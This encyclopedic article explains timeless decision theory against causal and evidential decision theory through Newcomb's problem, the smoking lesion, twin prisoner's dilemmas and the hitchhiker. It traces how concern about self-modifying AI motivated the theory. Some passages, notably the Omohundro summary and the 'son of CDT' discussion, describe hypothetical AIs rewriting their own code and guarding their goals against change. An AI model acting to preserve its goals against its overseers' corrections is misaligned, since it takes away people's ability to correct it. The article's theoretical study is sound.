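# Timeless decision theory and its role in the rationalist community's reasoning about AI risk

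## Newcomb's problem and the two older theories of rational choice

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). It tells an agent to choose as if she were determining the output of the computation she is running everywhere it runs, whether in her own head, in a copy of her, or in the mind of someone predicting her choice. Yudkowsky offered it as an alternative to two theories that philosophers had argued over for decades, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). CDT and EDT usually give the same advice in ordinary life. They disagree on a small group of puzzles in which an agent's choice is evidence of something she cares about but does not cause it, and much of the case for TDT rests on the same puzzles.

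The theory came out of the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, the forum on human reasoning that he founded in 2009. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which was still called the Singularity Institute when it published the 2010 paper. MIRI worked on what Yudkowsky called friendly AI, a machine far more capable than people that would not harm them. Such a machine might be able to rewrite its own code, including the rule by which it makes choices, and its designers would want to know which rule it would end up with. In a LessWrong post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that CDT was useless as a foundation for designing such a machine, because a self-modifying agent built on CDT would soon drop it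 if it expected to meet puzzles like the ones below. Someone at the institute's summer project had asked for a piece of the friendly-AI problem that other people could work on, and decision theory was the only one Yudkowsky could think of.

### The two boxes

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act.

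EDT and CDT both tell the agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about what an outcome's "probability if the agent performs the act" means. EDT reads it as the conditional probability of the outcome given the act, while CDT reads it as how likely the act would make the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, but the first toss has no effect on the second. In Yudkowsky's plain-English versions, an evidential agent does whatever she would be glad to hear she had done, while a causal agent does whatever she expects to have a good physical effect.

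The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle on which these two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in box B if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, and she knows all of this.

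| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked only for a being in whose predictions one has enormous confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a defence of TDT's successor, make the predictor right 99% of the time, which keeps the sums easy. Suppose too that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. An agent who follows EDT then treats her own choice as evidence about box B:

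- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. She would do so even with a much less accurate predictor, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

An agent who follows CDT starts from the fact that the box is already full or already empty. Call the probability that it is full *p*. Her choice has no effect on *p*, so the same *p* appears in both sums:

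- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by exactly $1,000, whatever *p* is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence. But the predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so the causal agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

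One-boxers argue that the aim is to get as much money as possible, and people who take one box end up with more. Two-boxers answer that they never had a chance to get the million. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers but didn't get rich by buying the more expensive ticket. On the two-boxers' view, a one-boxer who finds a million could have taken both boxes and left with $1,001,000.

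Schwarz also gives what may be the best argument for taking two boxes. Suppose a friend of the agent has seen inside box B and wants her to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is empty or full. The agent knows this without having to ask, and it seems perverse to do the opposite. Yet if she is the sort of person who finds this argument convincing, box B is very probably empty. Neither side has made an arithmetic error, and more than fifty years of argument have not settled the dispute. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

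### The chewing gum

Following EDT gets you the million in Newcomb's problem, but in other problems it leads to what looks like a plainly bad choice. In an example Yudkowsky invented, a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people prone to abscesses and also gives them a taste for gum. The gum itself kills the bacteria that form the abscesses. The death rates are as follows:

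| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it. An agent who follows CDT chews, because chewing cannot change her genes and she therefore treats the probability that she has the gene as the same whether or not she chews.

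Under EDT the agent compares chewers with non-chewers instead. If, for example, 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene, then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, against about 15% of non-chewers. (Yudkowsky gives overall rates of 90% and 10%, which fall just outside the range the table allows, but the argument doesn't need those exact figures.) Learning that she had chewed gum would be terrible news, so she goes without it. She gives up the protection of gum to avoid a sign of a gene that she already either has or lacks. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news.

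Philosophers call this type of case Solomon's problem, after a version about King Solomon that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. They also call it the smoking lesion, after a version in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky chose gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers find it hard to set that aside.

Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by giving people a craving, the agent can notice whether she has the craving before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, chewing gives her no further evidence about her genes, so EDT allows her to chew. However, Yudkowsky notes that the defence's own proponents believe it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent who relies on it would then lose the million that made EDT attractive.

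EDT has another awkward consequence, which Schwarz sets as an exercise. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to show her what is in box B unless she pays £100,000. An evidential agent who has seen inside the box will take both boxes whatever she sees, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about the contents. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that the box is empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects £11,000 from refusing and £890,000 from paying and then taking only box B, so she pays to avoid learning what is in the box.

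Neither theory recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum. Gibbard and Harper thought this was correct, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, a fact already in place decides whether the agent gets the large prize, her choice is only a sign of that fact, and she can take a small sure gain. On their view, leaving the $1,000 is silly for the same reason that refusing the gum is. Nozick, who leaned towards two boxes, was less sure, and asked one-boxers to explain how the cases differ. TDT is partly an attempt to answer that question, and under it an agent takes one box and chews the gum.

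### Playing against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example in game theory of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both do badly as a result. Each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate, and both get $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They play only once, so neither can punish or reward the other later. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating.

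Suppose the other player in a prisoner's dilemma is a psychological copy, who sits in a separate room but reasons in exactly the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with "my copy cooperates" replacing "box B is full". David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems are the same for the purposes of decision theory, and the two theories disagree here too. A causal agent defects because she cannot affect her copy's choice, and her copy does the same, so each gets $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that her copy cooperates too, and each gets $1,000,000.

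This version matters because it replaces the predictor from another galaxy with two agents who think alike, even if imperfectly. In Schwarz's example, the prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. A prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects to serve 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent. EDT favours silence whenever her confidence is above two-thirds. An experiment by Douglas Hofstadter bears on whether real people can ever justifiably be that confident about each other.

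Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to twenty friends in 1983 for a *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He asked each friend to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. If all of them cooperated, each would get $57; if all defected, each would get $19. Hofstadter hoped they would reason that all twenty faced the same problem and were using reason alone to solve it. If the problem has a rational answer, that answer is the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and the first is better. The same argument would apply even if the other players had already sealed their answers in envelopes.

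Hofstadter called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the others in the group to do the same. They do not influence one another. When a child corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she changes her mind about what the other child must have written, but her correction has no effect on that child's answer.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. Defectors got $43 each and cooperators $15. Of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports, one had flipped a coin and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The argument is about people who reason alike and know it, so the result does not refute it, but it shows how easily that condition fails. Hofstadter had picked clever people and written them a letter to make their situations identical, and they still reasoned differently. Superrational cooperation is therefore risky among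 humans. The case for it would be much stronger with two running copies of one program, and Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's idea.

### The hitchhiker

In all the puzzles so far, one of the two older theories gives the answer that most critics of the other want. In the last puzzle, an agent loses by following either theory. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver stops, and Parfit offers a large reward for a lift, payable when he gets home. In this story, Parfit never does what would be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Once he is home, he would only lose money by paying, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

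The rationalist community's versions have higher stakes. In Yudkowsky's 2009 version, the traveller is about to die of thirst, the price is $100 from a cash machine in town, and the driver is purely selfish and an expert at reading faces. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the price to $1,000, have the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy, and treat death as a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. On those figures, a traveller who would not pay loses $990,000 on average, while one who would pay loses about $11,000, of which $10,000 comes from the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her.

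At the cash machine, a causal agent sees that paying can no longer bring about her rescue, so she doesn't pay. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe and would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay.

Parfit argued that the self-interest theory he was examining can imply, without contradiction, that it is rational to make oneself trustworthy if one can but irrational to make the sacrifices a trustworthy person makes. He did not conclude that refusing to pay is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal decision theorists can treat Newcomb's problem the same way. A sensible person who saw the game coming would train herself to take one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that a machine could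 keep using after it had examined its own workings, and he saw such advice as a sign that the rule behind it was wrong.

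## Why a new theory was wanted: precommitment and self-modifying AI, 2001 to 2010

### Binding oneself in advance

Causal decision theorists agree that a person who hears about Newcomb's problem early enough should bind herself to take one box. If she does so before the predictor studies her, her commitment causes the predictor to put the million in box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who has bound herself expects $990,000, and a causal agent who hasn't expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. But if she first hears of the game after the predictor has studied her, she takes both boxes, and according to causal decision theory she is right to do so.

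Yudkowsky built the early part of the 2010 paper on this reversal. Economists call an agent *dynamically inconsistent* if she can foresee abandoning the plan that now looks best to her, even though she will learn nothing that the plan didn't already allow for. Ulysses, the usual example, knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer for the rocks, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. The economist Maurice Allais described preferences in the 1950s that lead to a similar reversal. Many people prefer a sure prize to a larger but slightly risky one, yet prefer the larger one when both are unlikely. If they must first win a preliminary lottery to get the choice, they plan to take the risk, but once they win they want the sure prize.

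The song changes what Ulysses wants, and Allais's choosers violate the rules of expected utility. The causal agent's case is odder because she wants money throughout and maximises expected utility at every moment, and the only thing that changes is how much of the world her choice can still affect.

The philosopher Edward McClennen described two ways of coping with dynamic inconsistency. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out, binding herself in advance if necessary. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. A causal agent who pays for a binding device is being sophisticated. Resoluteness would save her the fee, but it requires her to have made a plan earlier, which she can't have done if she hears of the game too late.

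Academic philosophers have made a related complaint. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that people should never choose an act if they know that some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports extending it to sequences of choices, and he constructs cases in which agents who follow causal decision theory seem to violate the extended principle. Schwarz, who favours taking both boxes himself, calls these cases "great puzzles" in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*.

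### Newcomb's Soda

EDT has a corresponding fault. The chewing-gum case can't show it, because an agent has her genes from the start and so can't commit herself before she gets them. Yudkowsky therefore replaced the gene with a drink.

In Newcomb's Soda, an agent volunteers for a double-blind trial and drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal probability. The "chocolate soda" produces a desire for chocolate ice cream and the "vanilla soda" a desire for vanilla, but she cannot detect the desire by introspection. She then chooses which ice cream to eat. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000 after the study. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000, whichever soda she drank. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

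When she stands in front of the ice cream, an agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about her soda:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She eats chocolate. Now suppose that she can commit herself to a flavour before she drinks anything. A commitment at that point is no evidence about which soda the random procedure will give her, so her chance of the million is 50% either way:

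- Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

An evidential agent would pay up to $1,000 beforehand to stop herself from making a choice she will later think is worth $799,000 more than the alternative. A causal agent eats vanilla whether she decides early or late, because her choice of ice cream doesn't affect which soda she gets.

A defender of EDT could resist the example. Yudkowsky made the desire unconscious to rule out the tickle defence, in which the agent notices her craving and takes it into account. But the 90% figures presumably describe people who mostly ate what they wanted. An agent who knows that she picks her ice cream by calculating expected utility might conclude that her choice is weak evidence of which soda she drank, and EDT would then allow her to eat vanilla. The example counts against EDT only if her deliberate choice is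 as good a sign of the soda as other people's choices are.

If it is, the two problems line up as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, choosing on the spot | Both boxes | Vanilla |
| CDT, committing beforehand | Box B only | Vanilla |
| EDT, choosing on the spot | Box B only | Chocolate |
| EDT, committing beforehand | Box B only | Vanilla |

Causal and evidential agents disagree when they choose on the spot, but they would commit themselves in advance to the same acts. Yudkowsky uses this to answer Nozick's question of how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the gum. A causal agent would commit to taking one box if she could do so in time, and an evidential agent would commit to choosing vanilla. Yudkowsky made the same point about source code in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post that outlines the theory. He wrote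 that philosophers had long wanted something between CDT and EDT, and that people who could rewrite their own code would make themselves take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking-lesion problem.

Yudkowsky was trying to make precommitments unnecessary. In the same post he called the need for them "an expensive retreat to second-best". A binding device may cost money, and it helps only an agent who sees the problem coming and has the device available. In the 2010 paper he imagines an agent called Gloria who makes the choices that the other agents would have liked to commit themselves to. She takes only box B even if she first hears of the game when the boxes are in front of her, and she would pay nothing for a way to bind herself. Similarly, a hitchhiker who follows TDT can honestly promise to pay the driver, because she will still see reason to pay him when she reaches the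 cash machine.

### Machines that can rewrite themselves

Dynamic inconsistency is mostly a nuisance for humans, but it mattered more to Yudkowsky because he was thinking about machines that could respond to it by changing their own code. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent machine, he argued that an AI able to make real-world plans might improve itself far beyond the human level, and quickly by human standards. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he thought it might work for a while but would fail completely in the long run.

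*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists three things that friendly AI requires. The first is keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself, so that the AI's good intentions survive its own revisions. Yudkowsky thought at the time that this was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", and that the hard part was finding a framework for the invariant that would not wipe out the human species. He seems to have changed his mind. A later biographical note on the website Edge lists among his main concerns a reflective decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

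Like Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Omohundro (2008) expected AIs to try to change their own design. He argued that almost all advanced AIs would have a drive to improve themselves. He also expected them to modify themselves with great care, since a machine that garbled the description of its goals would work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. This gives a machine a reason to protect its goals, but not a similar reason to protect its decision rule, because it might pursue the same goals more successfully under a different rule.

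In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI with access to its own source code can easily precommit. An AI that would take both boxes, but thinks it might one day face Newcomb's problem, will rewrite itself to take one. If it expects problems of this kind but doesn't know which ones, it will have to give itself a disposition that suits them in general, so an AI built to use causal decision theory will soon stop using it.

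A decision rule is *reflectively consistent* if an agent who uses it would not wish to replace it with another. It is dynamically consistent if the choices it produces at different times fit together. CDT fails both tests if the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, and EDT fails both if she expects to face Newcomb's Soda.

### Son of CDT

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015) considered the objection that designers could leave a clever machine to notice and repair the fault itself. They accepted that a causal agent would repair part of the fault, but argued that the agent would leave the rest and even resist some attempts to fix it.

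Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The example has four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two copies has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play each other.

At step 1 a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate. Its copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both players to cooperate and raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent instead reaches step 3 unchanged, the other copy's code is by then a separate object that it cannot affect. Rewriting itself to cooperate would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other copy does, so it leaves itself alone. The other copy reasons the same way, and both defect. The agent's goals are the same at both steps, but at step 3 it counts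 fewer things as effects of its choice.

So a causal agent rewrites itself to take account only of what the rewrite can cause. Rationalists call the resulting program "son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains the rule with two versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the new program, the program takes one box. If the predictor instead examined the old agent and inferred what the new program would be like, the new program takes both boxes. The predictor may be equally accurate in both versions, but the new program's choice depends on whether the predictor's knowledge of it came, through some chain of causes, from the moment of the rewrite.

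The distinction depends on what the new program can influence, though people often describe it, nearly correctly, as one between correlations that arise before the rewrite and those that arise after it. If a predictor makes a forecast next week from a backup of last week's code, the new program cannot influence that forecast, even though it comes after the rewrite. A commenter on the essay *Can You Control the Past* pointed out that conversation doesn't help either. If two causal agents persuade each other to adopt a better theory, they will still take both boxes whenever the predictor made its forecast before their conversation, even if it foresaw how the conversation would end.

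Soares and Fallenstein show what this could cost in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides.

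The sensible course is for the system to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that the researcher is studying a model built from code he already has, so nothing the agent does now will change how the model behaves. If the model rewrites itself, there will be no blackmail whatever the agent does. If the model doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will do better to pay and lose $100 million than to refuse and lose $150 million. The agent therefore stays willing to pay. The model does the same, and the researcher releases the virus. If the agent were certain of being blackmailed, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch that would have protected it. Any program it would choose to become has the same weakness.

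In *Ingredients* Yudkowsky called the program that a causal agent would write a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT". The lesson for designers doesn't depend on that judgement. If they build a causal agent and let it revise itself, they will end up with something that is neither CDT nor TDT, and how it treats other agents will depend on when and how it first rewrote itself. (Soares and Fallenstein's agents are idealisations with complete knowledge of the world, and no real program could be one.)

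It is harder to say whether the result is irrational. By its own standards, the causal agent has made the best available change at every step. But it would also turn itself into an agent that picks options in alphabetical order if it expected a large enough reward for doing so. So a rule isn't rational just because an agent would adopt it, and Yudkowsky needed a further test.

### Does rationality mean winning?

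Yudkowsky judged decision theories by how well the agents who follow them do. "Rational agents should WIN", he wrote in *Regret of Rationality*. Winning need not be selfish, since an agent who cares about other people wins by making them happy. He proposed to start with the agents who leave with the most money and work out what they have in common, rather than decide what is reasonable and then ask how reasonable people fare. People who take one box leave with a million dollars, so he thought any theory on which they are irrational must be wrong about rationality.

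Causal decision theorists already had an answer. Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will do well. The philosopher James Joyce made the point through a conversation between Rachel and Irene, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. Rachel took the extra thousand and found no million, while Irene left the thousand and got the million. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits that she does, because the million would have been there if she had been Irene's type. But she is wishing for Irene's options, and she still thinks Irene made the wrong choice between them.

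People can benefit from being irrational. If a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who sincerely believed that the Thames runs through Paris, it might be worth acquiring that belief even though it is false. Yudkowsky had to show that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is not like the billionaire.

Yudkowsky did so by asking what the payoff depends on. He could imagine a being who rewards only people born with a particular gene, whatever they choose, and another who rewards only people who describe their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, with nothing for people who pick the same option for some other reason. Doing badly in either game would not show that anyone had reasoned badly. But Newcomb's predictor pays everyone who would take one box, however they reach that decision. Yudkowsky argued that it is reasonable to envy other people's genes, but that an agent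 who envies nothing about another person except her choice should make the same choice.

The 2010 paper made this a condition on problems. A problem is *decision-determined* if the payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how she decides. Yudkowsky regards such problems as fair and thinks a good decision theory should do as well as possible on them. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, but the alphabetical game is not.

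This answers the charge that the predictor rewards a particular way of thinking. But Rachel can accept all of it and still insist on comparing only people who faced the same boxes, among whom two-boxers do better. Yudkowsky also raised the stakes with an example in which a parent's daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. The example vividly shows how much someone would want to be the kind of person who takes one box, but Rachel had already admitted that.

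In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the disagreement sharper by making both boxes transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there, and taking both boxes will certainly bring her $1,000 more than taking one. Yet almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks that taking both is rational, and he rejects measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. The slogan about winning can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether winning means doing better than the alternatives in one's actual situation or being the kind of agent who ends up in good situations.

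TDT also has trouble with problems that are not fair. In the comments on *Ingredients*, a reader described a game run by Omega, the rationalists' usual name for the predictor. Omega pairs AIs for a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Omega's own entrants follow TDT and can't rewrite themselves, and the agent must submit one more program. If she submits a causal program, each of Omega's entrants has an even chance of meeting it or another TDT program. The causal program will defect, so an entrant's expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates. If it defects, the other TDT program will defect too, and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and the causal program gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. Even an agent who follows TDT would therefore submit the causal program, and if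 she had to play in person, she would rewrite herself to defect.

Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems for which he claimed reflective consistency, because Omega's entrants respond to how the submitted program reasons as well as what it does. That is correct, but the restriction leaves out a lot. Machines that can read one another's code may well respond to one another's reasoning, and Yudkowsky granted that he did not yet understand such cases well. Yudkowsky and Soares were similarly careful about TDT's successor, which they called reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know".

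### From a shelved idea to a paper

Others besides Yudkowsky were looking for a theory of this kind. According to *Timeline of Decision Theory*, first compiled by Issa Rice, the programmer Hal Finney in July 2002 raised ideas on a mailing list that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, later judged close to some of those behind TDT. Dai sketched a forerunner of updateless decision theory (UDT), a rival to TDT, in a March 2006 email. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent, came out that May. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a procedure of Joshua Von Korff's under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking-lesion problem.

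By January 2008 Yudkowsky had worked out a theory. He wrote in *Regret of Rationality* that he had begun to write it up but shelved it when he saw it would be a small book, because he had more important books to write. He said he would return to it if someone let him submit it as a PhD thesis. He repeated the offer in July 2009, when he posted the problems the theory could not solve.

In August, Dai opened *Towards a New Decision Theory* by saying there seemed little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's theory in print any time soon. He proposed an alternative, the first version of UDT, and asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a known computation will output. Yudkowsky replied within a week with *Ingredients*, which lists the parts of the theory for readers who might want to reconstruct it themselves.

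Yudkowsky's full paper followed in 2010. He claimed in the abstract that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could. Soares and Fallenstein note that the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached the paper's central idea independently and published it in 2012.

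## How timeless decision theory reaches a decision, 2010

### Two calculators

In a thought experiment, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will both multiply 678 by 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday. An observer has checked both transistor by transistor, so she knows they will work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks these equally likely. She doesn't know which number either screen will show, but she knows both will show the same one, even though no signal could travel between them in time.

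Yudkowsky builds TDT on this example because he thinks ordinary causal diagrams can't represent what the observer believes. He takes these diagrams from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For instance, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects how slippery it is. If two variables are correlated, either one affects the other or something else affects both. In the second case, an observer who knows the common cause completely learns nothing more about one variable from the other.

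Suppose, for example, that someone rolls a die and sends the result in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. A helper in each place rolls another die and adds its number to the one in the envelope. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune cannot be 4. But once an observer has seen the number in the envelopes, the Mongolian total gives no further information about the Neptunian one.

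The calculators also have a common cause, the factory that made them. The observer already knows everything about how they work, but she could still learn what one screen shows by looking at the other. A diagram containing only physical causes would treat the screens as independent once she had inspected the machines. It would give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, which she knows can't happen. Suppose a $2 ticket pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. The ticket pays whichever answer is right, but someone who relied on the diagram would give it a 75% chance of paying, value it at about $1.58, and turn down a guaranteed profit of 10 cents.

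Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each calculator's screen. The observer can learn the node's value only from a physical process that does the same multiplication, such as a third calculator or her own work with pencil and paper. Yudkowsky denies that this commits him to the view that numbers exist outside the physical world and act on transistors. The node represents something the observer doesn't know, and he claims only that her uncertainty about it behaves as though the answer were a cause.

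Some statisticians would object that the product of two numbers is fixed and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who has to bet on it needs a number for how strongly she believes each possible answer, and that she will lose money if those numbers break the rules of probability.

The link between the two screens is a logical correlation, meaning that both numbers come from the same computation and neither causes the other. A computation here is an algorithm with its inputs filled in, so it has the same answer everywhere. Multiplication is an algorithm, for example, and "678 × 987" is a computation. Two calculators of the same model have no such link if they are working on different problems, which matters when the computations are people's decisions.

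### Putting the agent in the diagram

Yudkowsky's other addition is a node for the agent's own decision, which he treats as the output of a computation. His example is Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. If the copy takes only box B, they put the million in it; otherwise they leave it empty. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses, after hearing the same recorded instructions as the copy. The diagram has these arrows:

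- from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy and to Andy at 8 a.m.
- from the output of Andy's decision computation to the copy's choice and to Andy's own choice
- from the copy's choice to the contents of box B
- from the contents of box B and Andy's choice to the money he takes home

An outsider who inspected Andy at 7 a.m. might not be able to work out what he would choose, but she would still expect Andy and his copy to choose alike, for the same reason she expects the calculators to agree.

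According to Yudkowsky, causal decision theorists already reason like this about everyone except themselves. He imagines one called Bob, who has watched the Predictor be right in a thousand games. When the next player takes only box B, Bob expects it to be full. But on his own turn, he switches to a diagram in which his choice has no causes, and concludes that he would get nothing if he took only box B.

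Everyday cases give reason to model decisions as having causes. If doctors chose which patients got a new drug, they might unintentionally favour the healthier ones, so clinical trials assign patients by a coin flip or a random-number program. Yudkowsky adds that one can use these "timeless decision diagrams" without accepting TDT. The diagrams give probabilities, but a theory of choice is still needed to determine which of them matter.

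### What the three theories add up

TDT calculates expected utility as EDT and CDT do, but with a different probability for each outcome:

- EDT: U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)
- CDT: U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | do(*a*))
- TDT: U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × P(*o* | do(*C* = *a*))

Here *a* is an act, *o* is a possible outcome, u(*o*) is its utility, and *C* is the output of the agent's decision computation. P(*o* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. "Do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. To calculate its effects, one removes the arrows into a variable, sets the variable to the chosen value, and follows the arrows out of it. For example, seeing wet pavement is evidence of rain, but pouring water on the pavement doesn't change the chance of rain, so P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain).

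The third line adapts Pearl's notation to Yudkowsky's rule. In the LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he describes the probability in words as the chance that an outcome would follow if "this computation yields A", given the rest of the universe. TDT therefore performs the same operation as CDT, but it cuts the output of the agent's computation, rather than her act, off from its causes.

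In Andy's case, CDT removes the arrow from his computation to his choice at 8 a.m. The copy's choice and the contents of box B then stay the same whatever Andy does, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Under TDT, Andy sets the output of the computation instead. He chooses "take only box B" because the copy then takes only box B, the experimenters put in the million, and he gets $1,000,000. If the output were "take both", the copy would take both, box B would be empty, and he would get $1,000.

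The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The agent draws a diagram with a node for the output of the computation she is now running, and arrows from it to everything that depends on that output.
2. She fills in what she already knows, including her own starting state.
3. She sets the node to each possible output in turn and works out what would follow.
4. She returns the output with the highest expected utility.

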